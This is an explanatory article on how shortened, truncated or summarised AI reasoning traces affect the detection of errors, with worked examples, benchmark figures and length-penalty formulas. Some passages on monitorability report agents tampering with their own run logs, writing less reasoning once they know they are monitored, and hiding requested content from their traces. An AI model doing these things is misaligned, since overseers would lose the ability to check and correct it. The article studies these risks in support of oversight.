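# Whether short or cut-off reasoning traces make AI errors harder to detect

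## What a reasoning trace is and how one is audited

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, often writes out intermediate reasoning before or alongside its answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Models produce it mainly because it improves their answers, but a person or another model can also read it to look for mistakes. Developers and users have reasons to want shorter traces, but these may give that reader less to check.

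Take a small problem. A jacket costs $80. A shop takes 25% off and then charges 10% sales tax on the reduced price. The customer should pay $66. Suppose a model answers $68 and shows this working:

1. The discount is 25% of $80, which is $20.
2. The reduced price is $80 − $20 = $60.
3. The tax is 10% of $80, which is $8.
4. The customer pays $60 + $8 = $68.

A reader who checks the list line by line finds the mistake at line 3, where the model taxed the old price. The reader can find it without having solved the problem first, and the fix is obvious.

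Now suppose the model writes only "After the discount and the tax, the customer pays $68." The reader can find out that the answer is wrong only by solving the problem independently and comparing results, and even that doesn't show what caused the error. The model may have calculated the tax on the original price, or it may have subtracted the 10% tax from the 25% discount and taken 15% off $80, which also gives $68. This matters little for the price of a jacket, but when a long proof that the reader could not have produced is reduced to one line, the reader has almost nothing to check.

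Here, a checker is any person, model or program that reads a solution to decide whether it contains an error. A step is the unit the checker judges, usually a sentence, a line or a paragraph. Where one step ends and the next begins depends partly on arbitrary formatting, as Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) faced this problem when they built *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, most of them at competition level. Some models had split their work into many fragments and others had put several inferences in one paragraph, so the team had a language model redraw the paragraph breaks before experts marked the errors. The number of steps is therefore a rough guide to how much reasoning a trace contains.

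### Raw trace, written solution and summary

People use the word "reasoning" for three kinds of text. The raw trace is what the model generates before it answers, including false starts. The written solution is the explanation in the reply to the user. The provider's summary is a shorter account that the company releases in place of the raw trace.

Outsiders normally get only the written solution from large commercial models, and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and many recent Claude models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that developers must ask for a summary and cannot get the raw text. Google also offers "thought summaries" of its Gemini models' reasoning on request.

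Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that each step away from the raw trace can lose or distort information. A summary may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a checker would use to judge how reliable a result is, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure these effects, since their experiments used open models whose raw traces they could read.

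*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open-weight models that had received misleading hints. A monitor reading only the reply would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the model's thinking text acknowledged the hint's influence. That figure concerns undisclosed influences on an answer, not mistakes in a solution, but it shows how much the thinking text and the reply can differ.

The distinction matters when reading research on error detection, because much of it tests written solutions. For instance, in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to answer hard physics questions in numbered steps with a boxed answer. Their checkers read those steps but not any hidden reasoning that came before them.

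### Omission, compression and truncation

An omission is a premise or inference that the conclusion needs but the trace does not state. Without line 3, the jacket working would still add $8 in line 4 but would not show where the $8 came from.

Compression means shortening a trace by prompting, training or editing, whether or not a needed step is lost. Truncation means cutting the trace off at some point. If the jacket working is cut off after line 2, what remains is correct, because the line containing the mistake is gone. Truncation happens in ordinary use. OpenAI warns developers that a response can hit its token limit (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the model is still reasoning, before any visible output appears. Whether an error remains in the trace depends on where the cut falls. Zheng and colleagues note that the solutions in the test set of PRM800K, an older dataset of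 marked mathematics solutions, stop at the first wrong step, so the error is still there to find.

A short trace can be complete. The model could have written "$80 × 0.75 + $80 × 0.10 = $68", a single line that shows the mistake. Anthropic's documentation includes a real example, a summary in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 in three lines of division, each of which a reader can check. Legibility is how easily a given reader, often a weaker model, can follow and use a trace. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures it partly by the reciprocal of the trace's length, so shorter traces score higher. The paper scores redundancy separately because length alone does not measure how much information a trace contains.

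### Length, completeness, validity and faithfulness

A trace's length is easy to measure by counting tokens or steps. Its completeness, meaning whether it states everything the conclusion needs, is much harder to determine because it depends on what the reader can supply. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of annotators marked as a necessary step and another did not.

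Researchers also disagree about whether a justification gap, a step whose conclusion may be right but whose stated argument is incomplete, counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues let annotators mark a step wrong for "missing crucial conditions, constraints, or necessary justifications" if the omission affected the solution's validity. Yeadon and colleagues told theirs not to label an omitted proof false merely because the justification was incomplete; if the model skipped a derivation and the next step was wrong, the error belonged to that next step. The same terse solution could therefore count as faulty in one dataset and error-free in the other, which makes results on short traces hard to compare.

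A trace is valid when every stated step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also requires the steps to be consistent with one another and with the final conclusion. A valid trace can still be incomplete. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that if someone deletes a step from a correct trace, the next step becomes incoherent because its premise is missing, but it remains valid because a reader could still deduce it.

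A correct final answer does not guarantee a valid trace. Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to problems in their hardest, olympiad-level set. Those solutions came from models that are now old, but Yeadon and colleagues still found reasoning errors in 24 of 154 correct-answer solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

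A faithful trace reflects what produced the model's answer. Nwadike and colleagues test this by altering a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached the answer. The four-line working for the jacket is faithful if the model really did tax the old price, even though that step is a mistake. If a model produces a memorized answer and then writes a sound derivation for it, the trace is valid but unfaithful. Some authors use "faithful" to mean logically consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to validity.

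Validity is the property that matters for finding mistakes in a solution, because the checker is judging the written argument. Faithfulness matters when someone wants to know why the model went wrong, or whether something it did not mention influenced the model. The term for this broader purpose is monitorability, which means how well a checker can tell some property of a model's behaviour from its trace or actions. Monitorability always depends on the checker, and Li and colleagues' definition reflects this by requiring a particular class of monitor to beat a baseline on cases it has not seen.

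### What an audit tries to establish

An auditor can check whether a solution contains an error, locate the error, or find its cause. Each task is harder than the one before it, for both experts and machines.

Most benchmarks require a checker to both detect an error and locate it. Zheng and colleagues give the checker a problem and a solution in numbered steps, and it must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. They ask for the earliest one because the steps after an error are hard to judge. If a solution sets x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still produce a wrong result.

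Even specialists often disagree about where an error occurs. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Zheng and colleagues required three matching verdicts from at most five experts and discarded roughly 30% of their solutions, mostly because too few experts agreed. The labels used to score error location are therefore less reliable than those used to score detection. Yeadon and colleagues recorded the first false step rather than the step most responsible for the final answer, because they considered judgements of responsibility less reliable.

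An audit can also appear to succeed without examining the reasoning. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight checker models the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions that the models caught rose by 29.9 percentage points. There was no evidence that the models caught more of the solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Comparing answers is also the only check possible on the single-line jacket reply, so a test that gives the checker a reference answer could make short traces look easier to audit than they are.

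Auditors can miss errors even when they have the full trace. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three models program code, another model's security analysis of the code with the complete trace, and the reference answer. Of the 34 analyses that human reviewers had judged incorrect, the jury labeled 4 incorrect.

### Scoring an audit

Suppose a checker reads 100 solutions, of which 40 contain an error. The numbers here are invented.

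| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Contains no error | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or recall: share of wrong solutions that the checker flags | 30 / 40 | 75% |
| False alarm rate: share of error-free solutions that the checker flags | 12 / 60 | 20% |
| Precision: share of flagged solutions that are really wrong | 30 / 42 | 71% |
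| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 30 / (42 + 40) | 73% |

No single figure is enough to judge a checker. One that flags all 100 solutions is useless, yet it has perfect recall, 40% precision and an F1 of 57%. Terse solutions can cause a milder form of this problem, because a suspicious reader may treat every skipped step as a mistake, which raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports such a trade-off in a working tool, an error detector that had higher recall but lower precision than the methods it was compared with.

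Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the same checker reads 1,000 solutions, of which 40 are wrong, it still catches 30 but now raises 192 false alarms. Precision falls to about 14%, even though the checker is no worse than before.

The term "F1" can mislead here, because Zheng and colleagues use it for the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A wrong solution counts as a success only if the checker names the right step. If the checker in the table had named the right step in 20 of its 30 catches, those accuracies would be 50% and 80%, and its F1 would be 62%. A checker that flagged every solution would score zero. Later work such as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) keeps this definition. Yeadon and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct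 solutions that the checker passes, which is 77.5% here.

### Why the length of a trace matters

Reasoning costs money. OpenAI says its models usually use between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per problem, and it bills them as output although customers never see them. Lower effort settings use fewer tokens. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning whether it returns a summary or no reasoning text at all, so omitting the text saves time but not money. This creates a financial incentive to make models reason in fewer words, through effort settings, prompts or a length penalty, which is a term in the training reward that lowers the score of longer outputs.

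People have begun to rely on traces for oversight. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors to watch other AI systems, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from most of the leading laboratories, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend investment in reading traces as one safety layer among several, while granting that traces are incomplete records. They warn that a length penalty might lead a model to shortcut important reasoning steps. In its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also expects technical and commercial pressures to threaten this kind of oversight.

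Longer traces are not necessarily better. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that they are typically more monitorable, but it covers misbehaviour and other properties of a model's conduct, not errors in a derivation. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* cites evidence that wordy traces hinder weaker models doing oversight and tire human readers. The narrower question for mistakes is whether shortening, cutting off or summarising a trace makes a checker less likely to find an error in the solution, and how it affects the false alarm rate.

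## How reasoning traces come to be short

Reasoning traces become short in several ways, and these remove different things. Whether a shorter trace makes an error harder to detect depends on what was removed. A model that works out the same sum three times can leave out two of the calculations and still show every step, but if it leaves out all three, a checker has to reconstruct the sum.

### Prompts that ask for terse notes

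The easiest way to get a short trace is to ask for one. *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving* (2024) tested an early version, which added "Be concise" to the usual request to think step by step and gave the model a concise worked example. Chain of Draft, a prompting method from Zoom Communications, is stricter. It asks models to think step by step but to use at most five words for each step, though Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did not enforce the limit.

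In one example, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. The ordinary chain of thought takes six numbered lines, one of which explains that the answer is the difference between the two amounts. The shortened draft is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". It keeps the arithmetic but leaves out what x stands for and why subtraction is the right operation.

The faulty working for the jacket might shrink in the same way to "80 × 0.25 = 20; 80 − 20 = 60; 80 × 0.10 = 8; 60 + 8 = 68". A reader who has the question can still find the mistake, but must first work out that the 8 is supposed to be the tax, which is easy with four numbers but would be harder with twenty.

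Xu and colleagues tested the method on grade-school mathematics problems with two models from 2024:

| Prompt | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: accuracy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 1 | 64.6% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 95.4% | 205 | 95.8% | 190 |
| Chain of Draft | 91.1% | 44 | 91.4% | 40 |

The prompts in these runs included example drafts hand-written by the researchers. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.5% with Chain of Draft, compared with 61.9% when it gave only an answer and 90.4% with a full chain of thought. The researchers suspect that the model had seen little text in this style during training. The drafts it wrote without examples seem to have left out work it needed. When the same model judged whether statements about sport were plausible, Chain of Draft cut its output from 189 tokens to 14 and its accuracy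 rose from 93.2% to 97.3%, so most of the longer text was not helping it on that task.

*Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (2025) objects that a five-word limit suits only some steps, and that a model may write more steps to compensate for short ones. Xu and colleagues describe the drafts as transparent, but they measured accuracy, token count and response time, and did not ask anyone to find mistakes in the drafts.

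### Length penalties in training

A prompt affects one reply, while a length penalty changes the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In the plainest version a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, an early example of training for brevity, took something off the score of long correct answers:

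R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)), where z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation of length

Accuracy is 1 or 0. The mean and standard deviation come from the model's correct answers to the same problem, so the formula does not penalize answers to hard problems for being longer than answers to easy ones. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps z to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter α (0 ≤ α < 1) sets the strength of the penalty.

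Suppose the correct answers to some problem average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α is 0.2.

| Attempt | z | σ(z) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | −1 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 2 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Wrong, any length | not needed | not needed | 0 |

A correct answer always scores more than 1 − α, here 0.80, so a long correct answer still beats a wrong one.

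The formula uses only the final answer and the token count. A correct attempt of 4,000 tokens scores 0.90. If the model leaves out a 500-token repeat of an earlier check, z falls to −0.5 and the score rises to 0.92. The score rises by the same amount if the model instead leaves out a 500-token derivation that a reader would need and still gets the answer right. The formula therefore rewards leaving out any step that the model doesn't need to write to reach the right answer, even if a reader would need it.

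Arora and Zanette trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). With the length penalty α set to 0.1, its traces on a standard set of mathematics problems fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. With α at 0.2, its traces on the AIME, a hard American school competition, fell from 14,000 tokens to 9,000, about 36%, and its accuracy fell by 2%. Much of the removed text was probably repetition, since the original model had written more than a page on 1 + 1. An α of 0.2 cut tokens by 77% on grade-school problems but only 22% on the AIME, compared with the same training without a penalty.

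The penalty can also have a strong effect even when α is small. Many training set-ups divide each attempt's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When every attempt is correct, the scores differ only because of length, and the division magnifies those differences. If the scores are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest attempt has an advantage of α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the result is √3, about 1.73, whatever the value of α. When Arora and Zanette tried dividing by the standard deviation, length and accuracy both dropped sharply, so they left that step out.

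Developers have since tried many other length penalties. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes some that are based on a target token count given in the prompt, and others whose strength varies with the model's accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, used plain truncation as the penalty and cut output length by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. They attribute the accuracy losses in previous work to poor optimisation rather than to crude penalties.

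Truncation had the opposite effect in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2025). It destabilised training, and the model's outputs became longer and filled with meaningless repetition. The paper's own method penalises only attempts longer than the median, and only on problems the model solved in all eight attempts. Stopping training early shortened traces by 18.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, while continuing shortened them by 37.5% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

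In that study, the researchers counted the tokens of the reasoning and the final answer together, because the model might otherwise have moved its reasoning into an unpenalized answer. Someone who checks the final answer instead of the raw trace may therefore find that it is shorter too. Although the researchers applied the penalty only to mathematics problems, the model's responses also shrank by 31.8% on a coding benchmark and 22.1% on logic puzzles.

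More recent work shows where penalties start to remove reasoning that the model needs. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, compared several methods on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. These are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9,250 | 68.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, no length penalty | 5,998 | 70.6% |
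| Implicit Compression Regularization (ICR) | 5,133 | 71.7% |
| Penalty based on a fixed length | 4,311 | 67.6% |
| Penalty relative to the other attempts | 3,967 | 64.4% |

The averages combine very different results on easy and hard problems. The penalty for length relative to other attempts cut the original model's tokens by 71% on grade-school problems and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the 2025 AIME, it cut tokens by 52% and lowered accuracy by almost ten points, which suggests that the training had removed reasoning the model needed.

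Wang and colleagues also tracked the correlation between length and correctness among attempts at the same problem. At the start of training it was negative. Shorter attempts were more often right, and the attempts contained repetition that could be removed. The correlation moved towards zero as the penalties took effect. The researchers treat a positive correlation as the sign of "underthinking", when further shortening would probably remove useful reasoning.

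ICR has no length term in its reward. It gives extra weight in training to the shortest correct attempt in each group, so the model learns from brief solutions that it has already found. This protects accuracy better, but the method still selects by answer and length. If the shortest correct attempt is short because it skipped a derivation, the training reinforces the skip. (Length penalties may also affect whether a trace discloses what influenced the answer, which is a different measurement from mistakes in a solution.)

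### Pruning and early stopping

Pruning deletes parts of a trace that the model has already written. A scoring rule ranks tokens or steps by importance and drops the lowest, and developers may then train a model on the edited traces. Early stopping ends the reasoning as the model writes it, when software detects signs that the model has settled on an answer, such as high confidence.

Both depend on the missing text being redundant. It often is, because reasoning models tend to keep checking an answer after they have found it. Wang and colleagues note that this can even lead a model to abandon a correct answer. But the text is less likely to be redundant when problems are harder. When they varied the maximum length of a response on mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose steadily with the length allowed. They also tested LC-R1, which they class with the truncation methods, on the smaller Qwen3-4B.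 On grade-school problems, it used 77% fewer tokens than the original model, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. On the 2024 AIME, it used 44% fewer, and accuracy fell from 61.9% to 41.4%.

Text that is redundant for the model may still be useful to a checker. Suppose a model gets $68 for the jacket, rereads the question, and notices that the tax applies to the reduced price. If the software stops the model at $68, the trace contains the four lines of working, including the mistake in line 3, but not the later passage that would have revealed the mistake. Pruning could also remove evidence of a mistake if its scoring rule treated a second, conflicting calculation as a repeat of the first.

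### Token limits and partial logs

A token limit cuts off a trace regardless of its content. Arora and Zanette used limits from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens as a baseline and scored incomplete responses as zero. Their original model averaged 14,000 tokens on the AIME, so the lowest limit would have stopped an attempt of average length a little over halfway through.

This kind of cut is usually easy to notice because the text breaks off without a conclusion. The user can raise the limit and rerun the problem, though the model may then reason differently. Shorter reasoning makes such cuts less common. The model that Li and colleagues trained on mathematics gained 3.7 points on the coding benchmark as its responses got shorter, and they attribute gains of this kind to fewer responses running over the limit.

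A partial log can be more misleading. The model finished its work and gave an answer, but the log keeps only part of the text, such as the first few thousand characters or the most recent messages. The checker sees the answer and some of the steps before it, and may not know that others are missing. If the log keeps only the end of the trace, a wrong value from the missing part can appear there as if it were given in the problem.

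A model might also create gaps in its own log. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI has reported that agents running on its GPT-6 Astra model tried to tamper with their own run logs, although the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that they succeeded in altering their reasoning.

### Provider summaries

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer developers summaries of their models' reasoning. The model still reasons at full length, so summarizing does not reduce its accuracy. The provider can still audit the raw trace if it keeps one, but outside readers have less information. A drop in accuracy can be a sign that a length penalty has shortened the reasoning too much, but accuracy figures cannot be used to tell whether a summary has left out a needed step.

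What a summary leaves out depends on the model that writes it. That model may keep every line of a short calculation, as in Anthropic's greatest common divisor example, or reduce pages of algebra to a sentence saying that the original model simplified the expression. If it tidies a muddled argument, the reader checks reasoning that the original model never produced. Developers can roughly estimate how much was cut because Anthropic and OpenAI charge for the full reasoning. A developer who is billed for 20,000 reasoning tokens and sees a 200-word summary knows that a great deal is missing but can't tell whether any of it was important.

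### Steps the model never writes

A trace may also lack a step because the model did it internally without writing it down. Language models do some calculation before they produce each token. GPT-4o used this kind of unwritten reasoning to answer 53.3% of grade-school problems correctly with about one token of output.

Newer models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports its findings on how easily monitors can oversee them. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve with no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. For the models AISI had tested before, the figure was at most about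 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are for a person, not of how long the model took.

For a problem of that kind, the whole trace could be a single number. Even a checker with complete access to the provider's logs would then find no derivation. However, the test measures what models can do when they can't write out their steps, and does not show how often they skip steps when they are free to write them.

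AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for ordinary use. In OpenAI's own tests, under conditions closer to ordinary use, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

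OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at what makes models better at unwritten reasoning. One factor is lower perplexity in the base model, the model as it stands before developers train it to follow instructions or reason at length. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of the first stage of training, so the ability to reason without writing tends to come with ordinary progress. Some changes to a model's architecture also increase this ability. OpenAI separately found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can make models better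 at controlling what they write in their traces. It calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It gathers evidence that base models with lower perplexity lead to finished models that do more without written reasoning, and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models. This correlation alone cannot separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of other things that improve between model generations. The post also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token. That would let the model do more consecutive steps between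 tokens. If the report is right, the jump from 6 minutes to 40 may be partly due to this design as well as to better prediction.

Unwritten reasoning probably also makes length penalties riskier. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model could still answer grade-school problems correctly after training had cut its reasoning by 90%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its output much less. The paper attributes this difference to the problems being too simple for the larger model. As models improve, harder problems also become simple for them, and a length penalty can then remove steps that a human reader still needs, with no loss of accuracy.

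### Repetition or needed steps

Mild length penalties, pruning and early stopping are aimed at repetition, and on easy problems that seems to be most of what they remove. Terse prompts mainly remove explanation. Token limits, partial logs, summaries and unwritten reasoning offer no particular protection to needed steps. Nearly every route can do either, depending on the conditions:

| Route | Removes mainly repetition or filler when | Can remove a needed step when |
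|---|---|---|
| Terse prompt | each calculation stays in the draft | a premise or reason does not fit in a few words |
| Length penalty | it is mild and the model solves the problem easily | the model can get the answer without writing the step |
| Pruning | the deleted text restates earlier text | the scoring rule considers only the effect on the answer |
| Early stopping | the model has settled on a correct answer | later text would have completed or corrected the argument |
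| Token limit or partial log | the model had finished and was rechecking | the step falls outside the part that survives |
| Provider summary | the raw trace goes over the same ground | the summary gives a result without its derivation |
| Unwritten reasoning | the model does not bother to repeat itself | the model does the step internally |

The accuracy figures in these studies show whether the model could answer correctly without the missing text, but a checker may need more of that text than the model did. Some methods try to shorten traces while keeping the steps a reader relies on, but most of the training described here rewards only correct answers in fewer tokens.

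Whether anyone can recover a missing step also depends on how the trace became short. A summary, a pruned trace or a partial log comes from a complete text, which the provider or developer may still have. No fuller version exists if the trace is short because of a terse prompt, a length penalty or reasoning the model never wrote down. A checker can ask the model to explain the gap, but the model will write a new explanation, and the step it gives may not be the one that led to the answer.

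## What happens to an error when its step is left out

When no fuller version of a trace exists, a checker has to fill any gap in it, which is a different task from judging a written step. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper on training checkers, defines the task of judging a step. The checker receives the problem and a list of steps, assumes the earlier steps are correct, and decides whether the last one validly follows from them. To judge line 3 of the jacket working, the checker compares "10% of $80" with the question, which applies the tax to the reduced price, and with line 2, which gives that price as $60.

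*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. If a step is left out, a reader can therefore no longer verify any later step that has it as a premise. The researchers had language models pick out each step's premises and then judge the step against those alone. They report that this identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than judging each step against all the preceding text, although the models also wrongly flagged more correct steps.

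Leaving out a wrong step can also hide the assumption that made it wrong. Suppose a trace goes from x² = 5x straight to x = 5. The missing step is dividing both sides by x, which is allowed only if x is not zero, and x = 0 is also a solution. A checker who sees the division can object to it. If the trace leaves the division out, the checker sees only an equation and a number that satisfies it, and has to reconstruct the step or solve the equation again to notice the missing solution.

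### The cost of rebuilding a derivation

A gap quickly becomes harder to fill as the number of inferences it covers grows. A simple model illustrates why, though it doesn't measure any real checker.

Suppose each point in a derivation allows b possible moves, such as adding two known quantities or applying a rule, and a trace merges k inferences into one. A checker who knows only the starting point and the final result, and searches blindly, may have to try b^k sequences of moves. If the trace gives the result of each inference, the checker can look for one move at a time, which takes at most k·b tries.

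| What the trace shows | Most checks needed | With b = 10 and k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the start and the final result | b^k | 10,000 |
| The result halfway as well | 2·b^(k/2) | 200 |
| Every intermediate result | k·b | 40 |
| Every intermediate result and the move behind it | k | 4 |

Even one intermediate result helps a great deal, so a trace can be much shorter than the full derivation and still be practical to check. Checking also takes longest when the conclusion is wrong, because no valid sequence exists and the checker has to try all 10,000 sequences to be sure. If the conclusion is right, the checker can stop once they find one that works. A checker who gives up after 2,000 can't tell whether the conclusion is wrong or a valid sequence is among the remaining 8,000.

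A mathematician checking a proof considers only the moves that look sensible, which reduces b, the number of options at each point. With two sensible moves at each point, a step that merges four inferences has 16 possible sequences, but one that merges ten has 1,024. A checker can avoid this search by solving the problem independently, but that is less useful for a proof, where the conclusion is already known and the question is whether the argument supports it.

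### An error that only the inputs reveal

A reasoning trace can contain a mistake even when its final answer and every intermediate value are correct. An example comes from iGSM, a synthetic benchmark of arithmetic word problems. A program generates each problem and records which quantities depend on which others, so a second program can check a trace line by line. All sums are modulo 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16, the remainder when 39 is divided by 23.

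*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem about manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The problem also mentions walruses, which are irrelevant.

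| Correct working | What the letter stands for |
|---|---|
| w = 18 | ilea in each manatee |
| A = 3 + w = 21 | manatees in each marsh |
| Q = A = 21 | salivary glands in each manatee |
| m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 | organs in each manatee |
| z = A·m = 21 × 16 = 14 | organs in each marsh |

Suppose a model writes m = A + w instead of m = Q + w. It has added the number of manatees in a marsh to the number of ilea in a manatee, which makes no sense as a count of organs. But A and Q are both 21, so m is still 16, the final answer is still 14, and the only sign of the mistake is the A written in place of Q.

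The mistake would lead to a wrong answer if the problem were slightly different. If each manatee had one more salivary gland, Q would be 22, m would be 17 and the right answer would be 12, but the faulty method would still give 14.

The benchmark's program checks that each name is defined before a line uses it, that each line uses exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity the question asks for. The table shows the results of these checks as parts of the faulty working are removed.

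| What remains of the faulty working | Names defined | Right inputs | Right arithmetic | Ends with the right quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five lines | passes | fails at m | passes | passes |
| All five values, without their inputs | nothing to check | nothing to check | nothing to check | passes |
| Every line except the one for m | fails: m is undefined | passes | passes | passes |
| The last line only | fails: A and m are undefined | passes | passes | passes |
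| The first three lines only | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| The answer, 14 | nothing to check | nothing to check | nothing to check | nothing to check |

Only the complete working reveals the mistake. The other failures in the table show that something is missing, and the correct working would fail in the same places if it were shortened the same way. Without the line for m, the correct and faulty versions are word for word the same, so no checker could tell them apart. The two versions are also identical when the five values appear without their inputs, and a checker that recalculated those values from the problem would find them all correct.

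### How often correct answers come with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained small language models from scratch on iGSM problems that needed up to 15 operations. Each model had 124 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They trained the main model only on valid traces with no unnecessary steps, then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each of several difficulty levels, including problems longer than any in its training.

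| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
| Invalid traces that passed the syntactic and arithmetic checks | 19 | 200 | 384 |

On the hardest problems, nearly a third of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. Just under half of these 750 traces had faults a reader could find without looking at the problem. Most of those did not parse, for example because they used an undefined symbol. The other 384 (51.2%) had the right form and correct sums, and the program could reject them only by comparing them with the problem. The program attributed none of the failures to wrong arithmetic, so redoing the sums would be a poor way to find these errors.

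In 377 of the 384, a step used the wrong inputs. The researchers sorted these by how the answer had survived:

- In 234, the values matched anyway, as in the manatee example.
- In 119, the step gave a wrong value, but a later step multiplied it by zero.
- In 20, the wrong value affected later steps but the answer still came out right. In one of these, the model got 15 for a quantity that should have been 6. The rest of the problem depended only on the difference between that quantity and another that was 5 greater, so the difference was 5 either way.
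- In 4, no later step used the wrong value.

The researchers did not shorten any traces, but these figures give some idea of what shortening could hide. If the 234 traces in the largest group had listed only values, without inputs, the faulty step in each would have looked right. In most of the other traces, the list would still have shown a wrong value, as long as the line containing it was not cut.

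The 31.6% figure should not be applied to current commercial models, because the researchers warn against extrapolating from small models and synthetic problems. Coincidences are also unusually common in iGSM, which has only 23 possible values and where about 15% of the answers are zero. The result held up when the researchers repeated the training. On the hardest problems, the share of correct answers with a valid trace was 68% in two runs and 71% in a third with twice as much training, although overall accuracy differed by about ten points between the first two. Yeadon and colleagues also found errors behind correct answers in frontier models' physics solutions.

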